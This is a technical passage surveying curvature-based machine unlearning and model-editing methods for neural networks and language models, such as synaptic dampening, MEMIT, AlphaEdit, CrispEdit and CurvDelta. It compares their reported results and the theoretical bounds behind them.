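| Weights after | (0.10, 0.02) | (4, 0.03) |
| Probability afterwards, retained | 55% | 99.97% |
| Probability afterwards, forgotten | 53% | 98% |

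The two networks behave almost identically before the update, but the update ruins only A. In network A, the retained answers are so certain that their squared gradients are almost zero. The weight w₁ therefore appears 50 times as important to the forget set as to the whole dataset, although the retained outputs depend on it twice as strongly as the forgotten outputs do. In network B, the forgotten inputs still get the right answer because w₁ alone is enough to produce it, as it would be after retraining. Computing the Fisher from the model's own predictions instead of the labels would reduce A's ratio for w₁ to 4.8, below the threshold.

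*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) removes the dependence on the loss by replacing each Fisher entry with the average absolute derivative of the squared length of the network's output vector. These derivatives require no labels and don't vanish as the network becomes confident. In the example, with the log-odds as the output, the ratio for w₁ is about 0.4 in both networks and the ratio for w₂ is 100, so only w₂ shrinks.

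The results still depend on the threshold α. In experiments on removing the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18, values of α from 5 to 25 gave 0% accuracy on rockets and at least 74.7% on the other classes. At α = 1, accuracy on the other classes fell to 16.9%, and at α = 50, the network still recognised 71.9% of the rockets. The same paper reports that the original method failed on the class "baby". With the setting that worked for rockets, it reduced accuracy on the other classes to 44.1%, compared with 73.1% after retraining.

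A network's failure on a deleted class doesn't prove that the information was erased, and erasure is even harder to judge when the deleted images are random. When Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on those images was 93.6%, compared with 94.1% after retraining and 95.3% for the original network. Even the original network, with nothing removed, was only 1.2 percentage points from the retrained one.

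They also tried to identify training images by how uncertain the network's outputs were. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, argue that membership tests are poorly suited to approximate unlearning. Tests that need little enough computation to be practical often mistake an unfamiliar image that the network classifies confidently for a training image. Tests that only classify an example as in or out of the training set also can't show that a method removed only part of the example's influence. No test based on outputs alone can detect traces that remain in the weights and would reappear in the outputs after a little fine-tuning.

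### Variation between training runs

Most of these results started from a single trained network. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 networks with 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every network. They removed five classes, one at a time, from CIFAR-100 and from CIFAR-20, which groups the same images into 20 broader classes.

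They also found that the reference code for synaptic dampening mistakenly averages gradients over a batch before squaring them, as the crudest version of elastic weight consolidation does. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across training seeds, in percentage points. Each value is calculated by averaging the variance over the forgotten classes and then taking the square root.

| Method | Forgotten class | Retained classes |
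|---|---|---|
| Synaptic dampening, reference code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Synaptic dampening, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free variant, reference code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free variant, corrected | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Lanyon and colleagues' claim that the correction makes the methods more stable holds for accuracy on the retained classes. But for ordinary synaptic dampening, the correction made accuracy on the forgotten class far less stable. At that variance, estimating the average forgotten-class accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 1,750 trained networks.

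The correction may have destabilised forgetting because it changes the meaning of α. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 on every image of a CIFAR-20 class and 0 on all others. The class is 5% of the data, so the correct ratio is 20. If the code averages gradients over mixed batches of 64 images before squaring them, the zeros from other classes shrink the average, and the ratio comes out at about 300. The same threshold, α = 10, therefore selects fewer weights after the correction, and Lanyon and colleagues didn't retune it. Their results show that a result from one trained network is weak evidence about the next, but not that an accurate Fisher is worse for forgetting. Since they measured only accuracy on test images, they can't tell whether any of the methods erased information.

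### Can the methods delete any example on request?

In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Luo, Yin and colleagues tested 20 configurations on a task with a known right answer. A small network assigns a probability to every colour-shape pair, and the training data contain each pair once. A network retrained without one pair gives that pair almost no probability and the others equal shares. The researchers requested the deletion of each pair in turn and drew samples from each edited network. They counted a pair as covered if a detector flagged it in at least 90% of trials after a request to delete it, and in at most 5% of trials after any other request.

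Retraining covered every pair. Synaptic dampening with α = 10 covered none, whether there were 16, 64 or 256 pairs. A diagonal-Fisher update also covered none. This update is an influence-style step that changes each weight by

(gᵢ − ḡ) / ((n − 1)(F + 0.01)),

where gᵢ is the gradient for the deleted pair, ḡ the average gradient over all n pairs, F the weight's entry in the empirical Fisher, and 0.01 the damping. In a supplementary test with 256 pairs, the deleted pair kept 93% of its original share of probability after this update and 100% after synaptic dampening, compared with 0.03% after retraining. On a logarithmic scale, the diagonal-Fisher update made less than 1% of the required change.

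This failure doesn't show that information about the deleted pairs remained. Luo and colleagues also tested a method that, in this setting, restores the network's initial random weights, removing everything it learned. That method covered no pairs either. The retrained network has to learn that one combination is missing, and a network with random weights can't reproduce that. The test therefore measures how closely an edited network imitates a retrained one, rather than whether information was erased.

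In the supplementary test, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which uses no Fisher matrix, covered none of the 256 pairs after 80 training steps but all of them after 800. A single curvature-based update did not work on this task.

### Language models

The evidence on language models is thinner. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then tried to remove 1% of it. Across five training seeds, the scores of some methods, such as reversed gradients, spanned nearly the full possible range. They report no result for synaptic dampening. They measured forgetting by statistically comparing the edited model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forgotten questions, but did not briefly fine-tune the edited models to see whether the forgotten answers came back.

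Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report removing knowledge about individual authors from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 in under eight minutes by changing less than 7% of its weights. Like synaptic dampening, their method, RELOAD, selects weights by a ratio of gradients. But RELOAD treats a relatively small gradient on the forget set as a sign that a weight already fits that set well, whereas synaptic dampening treats a large one as a sign that the weight is specialised to it. RELOAD also adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator, so the ratio is 1 rather than 0/0 when both gradients vanish.

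RELOAD then resets the selected weights to random values and trains the model on retained data. Because of this training, RELOAD's success doesn't show which interpretation of the gradients is right, although Newatia and colleagues report that every step of the method is necessary. A more direct test of erasure would adapt the relearning experiment that Golatkar and colleagues ran on image networks. It would fine-tune the language model on a few of the forgotten answers after unlearning, then check whether the model recovers the others faster than a model that was never trained on them.

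## Can model editing use flat directions safely?

Fisher forgetting hides old information by adding noise along flat (low-curvature) directions. Model editing methods use the same directions to store new information, such as a corrected fact. Methods that stay in these directions have made thousands of edits to an 8-billion-weight language model with little loss on common benchmarks. They have been less successful at leaving related facts unchanged, and in one test the side effects were at least 2,400 times larger than a theoretical bound.

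### The matrix that closed-form editors invert

ROME and MEMIT, two methods from 2022, change facts in a model by solving an equation instead of training it. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network whose last weight matrix, W, turns an input vector k (the key) into an output vector v = Wk (the value). Both methods treat W as a lookup table, in which the key for "the latest Olympic Games were held in" might produce a value that encodes "Paris". To replace "Paris" with another answer, they find a value that makes the model give that answer, then adjust W so that the same key produces the new value.

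ROME edits one fact and requires the new value exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or damage the model, so MEMIT minimises a squared error instead. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ be the new keys and values, and those of K₀ and V₀ a sample of old ones. MEMIT chooses the update Δ that minimises

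‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

At the minimum the derivative is zero:

((W + Δ)K₁ − V₁)K₁ᵀ + ((W + Δ)K₀ − V₀)K₀ᵀ = 0.

As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) notes, the derivation assumes that W already solves the least-squares problem for the old keys, so that (WK₀ − V₀)K₀ᵀ = 0. Subtracting this equation leaves

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

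The assumption holds automatically if V₀ is simply the layer's present output, WK₀. The network doesn't need to have converged.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ is proportional to the uncentered covariance of the layer's inputs. Apart from a factor of 2, the matrix that MEMIT inverts is the Hessian of the layer's squared error with respect to each row of W. It is not the Hessian of the network's loss, because it weights every change in the layer's output equally, even one that has no effect on the network's output.

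*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) states that for an inverse to exist, the old and new keys together must include as many independent vectors as a key has coordinates (6,400 in its example). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, uses 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, so having too few keys is rarely a problem. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it also multiplies the covariance of the old keys by 15,000 to set how much they count relative to the new ones. This scales all eigenvalues equally, so any zero eigenvalue stays at zero, whereas damping would raise it.

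Zero curvature can help here. Suppose keys have two coordinates, K₀K₀ᵀ has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and an edit must change the output for the key (1,1) by r. The formula gives Δ ≈ r·(0.0001, 0.99), which achieves 99% of the required change, almost entirely through the coordinate that the old keys rarely use. If the second eigenvalue were exactly zero, adding the new key would still make the matrix invertible, and the solution would be r·(0,1). This edit would achieve the full change and leave all the old outputs the same. ROME's formula, which follows from its exact constraint, inverts K₀K₀ᵀ alone, so it would fail in this case.

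In both cases, the output for an input missing from the sample can change a great deal. For the key (0,10), it would move by about 10r.

### Editing in the null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, keep only the part of the update that has no effect on the old keys. They take the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero and build the matrix P that projects onto them. Since PK₀ = 0,

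(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer is linear in W, so this equation keeps the old outputs the same however large the update is, without relying on a quadratic model. If every edited layer satisfies the equation for all the keys in a prompt, the later layers receive the same inputs as before and the model's answer can't change.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. The equation then holds only approximately, and small errors can build up over many edits. They also add the penalty ‖ΔP‖², which acts as damping with γ = 1 and makes the matrix in their formula invertible. Another term protects the keys of earlier edits.

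AlphaEdit was tested with 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, made 100 at a time, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. Its success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on six general language tests held up even after 3,000 edits, while scores with competing methods approached zero after 2,000. But the model's success on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The projection protects only keys in the span of the sample, and a related fact's key can lie partly outside that span.

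### From a layer's inputs to the network's outputs

CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, replaces the layer's squared error with a constraint on the whole network. It minimises the loss on the edits, subject to a limit on how far the model may move on a set of capability examples. To avoid requiring a converged model, it measures this movement with the Bregman divergence, which always has zero gradient at the starting weights w₀:

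D = ℓ(f(w), y) − ℓ(f(w₀), y) − ∇ℓ(f(w₀), y)·(f(w) − f(w₀)),

where f is the network's output and y the label. For squared error, D is ½(f(w) − f(w₀))². For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. The label cancels in both cases, so the constraint protects the model's existing answers whether or not they are right.

For the two-weight network at (½,½), where the output is ¼, the divergence is ½(ab − ¼)². The divergence has zero slope at this point, and its curvatures are those of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The ordinary loss still has a gradient of length 0.53 there.

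CrispEdit enforces the constraint by projection. It ranks directions by curvature, selects the highest-curvature ones until they account for a chosen share of the total (the energy threshold), and removes those directions from every gradient step. For curvatures of 10, 0.1, 0.001 and 0, a threshold of 90% removes only the first direction. The other three are much flatter, but one still has a curvature of 0.1.

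K-FAC makes this projection affordable. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each of a layer's two K-FAC matrices, defines a direction in the layer's weights, and the curvature along it is the product of their eigenvalues. If U_A contains the eigenvectors for the inputs and U_S those for the output gradients, the projection of a gradient matrix Q is

U_S [(U_Sᵀ Q U_A) ⊙ M] U_Aᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and M is 1 for flat pairs and 0 for steep ones. For a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, as in Llama-3 8B, an explicit projector would have 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. The eigenvectors and M together have about 280 million.

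Ikram and colleagues prove that CrispEdit's exact version permits every update that AlphaEdit's exact version permits in the same layer. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWa = 0 for the layer's input a on every capability example, neither the layer's outputs nor the network's outputs change on those examples, so the update has zero Gauss–Newton curvature. Ikram and colleagues describe AlphaEdit's set of updates as a strict subset of CrispEdit's, but their proof allows the two sets to be equal, as they are, for example, in a linear model with squared error.

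CrispEdit allows more directions than AlphaEdit when later layers don't use part of a layer's output. At (1,0), the two-weight network outputs 0 whatever the value of a. AlphaEdit would rule out any change to a because a's input is 1, but CrispEdit would allow it because a is a flat direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Changing a is safe only while b stays at 0. Edits along AlphaEdit's directions leave the covered outputs unchanged whatever their size, while edits along CrispEdit's additional directions are guaranteed to do so only approximately, and only if they are small.

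### Edit success and lost capabilities

Ikram and colleagues first compared the matrices on a small image network, where they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained it on MNIST digits and then on FashionMNIST clothing, projecting out the steep directions for digits. The Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks, closely followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix. K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss–Newton result. The covariance of the layer inputs, which AlphaEdit uses, did worse.

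Ikram and colleagues then made 3,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, changing one matrix in each of five layers. They used Wikipedia passages as the capability examples. Earlier studies often gave the model the beginning of the correct answer during testing, which inflates success rates. Ikram and colleagues instead let the model write freely and had another model judge the answer. The table shows results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions, with each question asked either in a short question-and-answer template or alone. MMLU contains exam questions, IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

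| Method | Edits, with template | Edits, question alone | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
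| CrispEdit, 100 edits at a time | 71.1% | 72.8% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with over seven hours for AlphaEdit. The GSM8K scores come from 200 questions and have a standard error of about 3 points, so the test can't detect a loss of 1 or 2 points.

The losses that Ikram and colleagues measured with AlphaEdit conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that 3,000 edits left general abilities intact. Ikram and colleagues used the version of AlphaEdit in a shared software library, which may explain part of the difference.

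CrispEdit's advantage also depends on whether the prompt uses the template. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikipedia facts, CrispEdit's success rate was 77.0% with the template and 28.4% without it, while AlphaEdit's was 72.9% with it and 73.9% without. AlphaEdit again lost more general ability, with its GSM8K score falling to 58.0%.

A smaller model's benchmark scores fell more under CrispEdit. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen-2.5, IFEval fell from 48.3% to 32.8% and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 52.0% to 42.0%. Results also depended on the energy threshold, which sets how much of the curvature is projected out. For CounterFact edits to Llama, projecting out 50% instead of 90% reduced GSM8K from 76.5% to 43.5%. Projecting out 99% kept GSM8K at 76.5% but lowered edit success with the template from 79.4% to 51.6%.

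None of these benchmarks directly measures whether an edit changes related facts. Ikram and colleagues test this in an appendix, using the older scoring method. On CounterFact, success on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.4% to 55.2% with CrispEdit and to 69.1% with AlphaEdit. MEMIT, which had ruined the model, scored 49.4%. CrispEdit preserved general skills better than AlphaEdit but damaged related facts more.

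### What low-curvature directions store

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for this pattern. The researchers used K-FAC to split weight matrices into components, as CrispEdit does, but deleted the flat components instead of editing along them. They did this to two matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight language model, keeping only enough of the steepest components to account for 60% of the total curvature.

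Before the deletion, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4% of them. Its other abilities survived to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
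| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Editing barely affected accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the rarest type, the names of companies' chief executives, by 78%.

Rare knowledge can have low curvature because the matrix averages curvature over all inputs. A memorised passage is very sensitive to certain weights, but different passages depend on different weights. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.001.

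K-FAC can make a direction that few examples use look even flatter than it is. Suppose a weight's input and the gradient at its output are both 1 on one example in 1,000 and 0 on all the others. The true average curvature is 0.001. K-FAC averages the squared input and the squared gradient separately, then multiplies the two averages, which gives 0.000001.

An experiment on image classifiers also supports this account. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. Deleting flat components reduced its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited classifier gave the right label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

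Removing recitation from the 7-billion-weight model did not require the curvature calculation. Deleting the smallest singular values of the model's weight matrices, which requires no data, reduced recitation to 3.0% and affected general text prediction about as much as the curvature method did. On a set of memorised historical quotations, recitation was 17.5% and 16.1% after the two methods. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the 1-billion-weight model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for deleting singular values.

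These results suggest that CrispEdit writes new facts into directions that already hold other rare facts. This may not be harmful, because an edit usually makes a much smaller change than deleting the components does. Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic depends especially on flat directions, yet Llama's GSM8K scores did not fall after CrispEdit's edits. But a benchmark of general skills can easily miss damage to facts that few questions test.

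The same reasoning may explain why CrispEdit needs so few capability examples. With 10 Wikipedia passages, the GSM8K score fell to 57.5%, but with 100 it stayed at 75.0%. A small sample can reveal directions that many inputs share, but will almost certainly miss one that matters for only one input in a million.

This is a particular concern for safety. Ikram and colleagues suggest using CrispEdit to remove harmful or invented answers, but they didn't test whether it preserves refusals of harmful requests. Wikipedia passages contain no refusals, so the constraint would protect refusals only if they relied on the same weights as ordinary text, or if the developer added examples to the capability set.

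### Long moves and long sequences of edits

Even on covered inputs, moving along a direction with zero curvature leaves the loss nearly unchanged only for short moves. In the two-weight network, a straight move of length 1 along the flat direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix at (1,1) raises the loss by 0.125 through a quartic term. If the editor instead recomputes the flat direction after every step of 0.1, ten steps follow the valley and raise the loss by 0.0008.

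In their image experiment, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For language models, they measured the capability curvature once, at the original weights. Their sequential version protects earlier edits by adding curvature from each batch of edits, but it doesn't remeasure the capability curvature.

K-FAC happens to prevent the bad move in the two-weight network. It treats layers separately and drops the off-diagonal entries of [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which leaves a curvature of 1 for each weight, so neither weight may move. In general, any direction with exactly zero K-FAC curvature also has zero Gauss–Newton curvature, because either the inputs or the output gradients along it are zero on every example. No such rule holds for directions with small positive curvature, which a practical energy threshold also allows.

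CrispEdit performed well on a larger set of edits. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama in a single run, its success rate was 77.4% with the template, and the edited model scored 71.0% on GSM8K. Success on questions asked alone was 31.1%, compared with 57.4% after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit, which makes its edits in sequence, had a success rate of 0.3%, and the model it edited solved none of the GSM8K problems.

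AlphaEdit may have run out of free dimensions. Each new fact with an independent key takes up one dimension of the layer's input, which has 14,336 dimensions in this model, and the edits can only use the dimensions that the old keys leave free. On the smaller Qwen model, whose layers have fewer dimensions, AlphaEdit collapsed after only 3,000 edits. However, Ikram and colleagues used settings tuned for Llama, so poorly chosen settings could also explain that failure.

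### Projecting the update instead of the gradient

Projecting each gradient doesn't guarantee that the weights move only in the permitted directions. Adam, the optimiser that Ikram and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurvDelta* that this rescaling can move the update outside the permitted directions.

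At (2,½), for example, the flat direction of the two-weight network is proportional to (4,−1). If the projected gradient points along this direction, Adam's first step changes both weights by the same magnitude, so it moves along (1,−1) instead. A step of length 0.1 along (1,−1) raises the loss by 0.006, compared with 0.000003 for a step of the same length along the flat direction.

CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the update itself. For each weight matrix, the optimiser trains an unrestricted matrix δ, and the network adds

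ΔW = P_out δ P_in

to its original weights. P_in removes the leading eigenvectors of the input covariance, and P_out removes those of the output-gradient covariance. Whatever the optimiser does to δ, the applied update stays in the permitted space.

This two-sided projection is stricter than CrispEdit's. Suppose each covariance has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, so the four curvatures are 100, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0001. With a threshold of 90%, CrispEdit removes only the direction with curvature 100. CurvDelta keeps only the direction with curvature 0.0001, because it removes every direction that involves a leading eigenvector. But CurvDelta doesn't need to store the full sets of eigenvectors. In one test it took 1,004 seconds, compared with 2,482 for CrispEdit and 537 for plain fine-tuning. The projection also works directly on the thin matrices of low-rank adaptation, and Xiao and colleagues call this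 version CurvLoRA.

Let κ be the largest K-FAC curvature that remains in a layer. No direction in the permitted space is steeper, so the estimated damage from all the edited layers is at most

½ Σ κ‖ΔW‖²,

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared changes in a layer's weights. The bound limits damage through both the curvature and the size of the update. A developer can calculate it without running the edited model, but it assumes that the quadratic model and K-FAC are accurate.

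### Unlearning and new skills

Xiao and colleagues tested CurvDelta on unlearning. The table shows results for SimNPO, a training objective that lowers the probability of the forgotten text. On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, they removed 10% of the data from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the p-value from a test that compares the model's answers with those of a retrained model. A value near 0 means that the test detects no difference between them. On MUSE, they removed the text of books from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

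| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE word-for-word recall | MUSE retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −26.8 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 69.1 |
| Retraining | – | 64.6 | 14.2 | 68.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −1.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 46.8 |
| Low-rank adaptation | −13.5 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 53.4 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 53.8 |
| CurvLoRA | −3.7 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

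On TOFU, CurvDelta roughly matched plain fine-tuning on forgetting and kept almost all of the model's utility. TOFU suits the method because the data used to measure curvature came from the same set of fictional authors as the knowledge the model had to keep. On MUSE, retained knowledge was 12.8 points lower than after retraining.

A projection can't correct a bad unlearning objective. When Xiao and colleagues used CurvDelta with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, its utility on TOFU was 65.5, but its forget quality was −228.7. Training had pushed the probability of the forgotten answers to zero, which made the model easy to distinguish from one that had never learned them. Neither benchmark result certifies that the forgotten data's influence was removed.

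Xiao and colleagues tested how much projecting the update matters by applying CurvDelta's projection to the gradients instead, as CrispEdit does. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model, projecting the gradients lowered utility by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. It lowered forget quality from −1.1 to −1.7 at one learning rate and from −0.2 to −0.7 at another. Adam's distortion of the step therefore had a measurable but modest effect in this test.

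CurvDelta can also protect old knowledge while a model learns a new skill, but it doesn't always beat simpler methods. After training on mathematics problems with CurvDelta, Llama 2 averaged 34.7% on mathematics and 41.8% on general knowledge. Replay, which mixes general text into the training data, reached 36.6% and 42.5%. After training on programming, CurvDelta scored slightly higher than replay on the new skill (40.5% vs. 40.3%) and kept more general knowledge (44.4% vs. 40.8%).

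### How far the bound is from the measured damage

Xiao and colleagues compared the bound with the drift they measured in CurvLoRA on TOFU. Drift here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on the retain set. The table shows four of their nine settings.

| Learning rate | Curvature projected out | Measured drift | K-FAC estimate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
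| 0.0001 | 50% | 0.039 | 0.0000000058 | 0.0000017 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.013 | 0.00000000052 | 0.000000012 |
| 0.0005 | 50% | 0.074 | 0.000000091 | 0.000030 |
| 0.0005 | 90% | 0.041 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00000012 |

The K-FAC estimate was below the bound in every setting, as the theorem requires, but the measured drift was between 2,400 and a million times larger than the bound. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic model's values are on a smaller numerical scale, and emphasise that the estimate, the bound and the measured drift rise and fall together. The bound can therefore help compare settings, but a developer can't use it to certify that drift stays below a given limit.

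The bend of the valley alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because it would add a quartic cost, which grows faster than the quadratic estimate as updates get longer. But when the learning rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005 with half of the curvature projected out, the estimate grew 16-fold and the measured drift only 1.9-fold. Treating the weight matrices separately can't account for the gap either, because with 196 edited matrices it can lower the estimated quadratic cost by a factor of at most 196. A constant error in the scale of the curvature could explain only part of the gap, because the ratio of drift to estimate varied about 30-fold between settings. Errors in K-FAC within each matrix remain a plausible cause, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure them.

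Choosing flat directions still helped. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues restricted updates to low-curvature, random or high-curvature directions, using the same number of directions each time. The low-curvature updates made the model forget more and preserved its utility, while the other two reduced its utility at the largest learning rate.

Drift also varied widely between methods. On the same TOFU task, it was 0.62 for plain fine-tuning, 0.75 for CrispEdit and 0.15 for CurvDelta. CrispEdit projects gradients to protect the model's existing predictions, yet it changed them more than plain fine-tuning did. Ordinary low-rank adaptation, which doesn't use curvature, had a drift of only 0.04, but it forgot much less, with a forget quality of −10.9 compared with −0.6 for CurvDelta.
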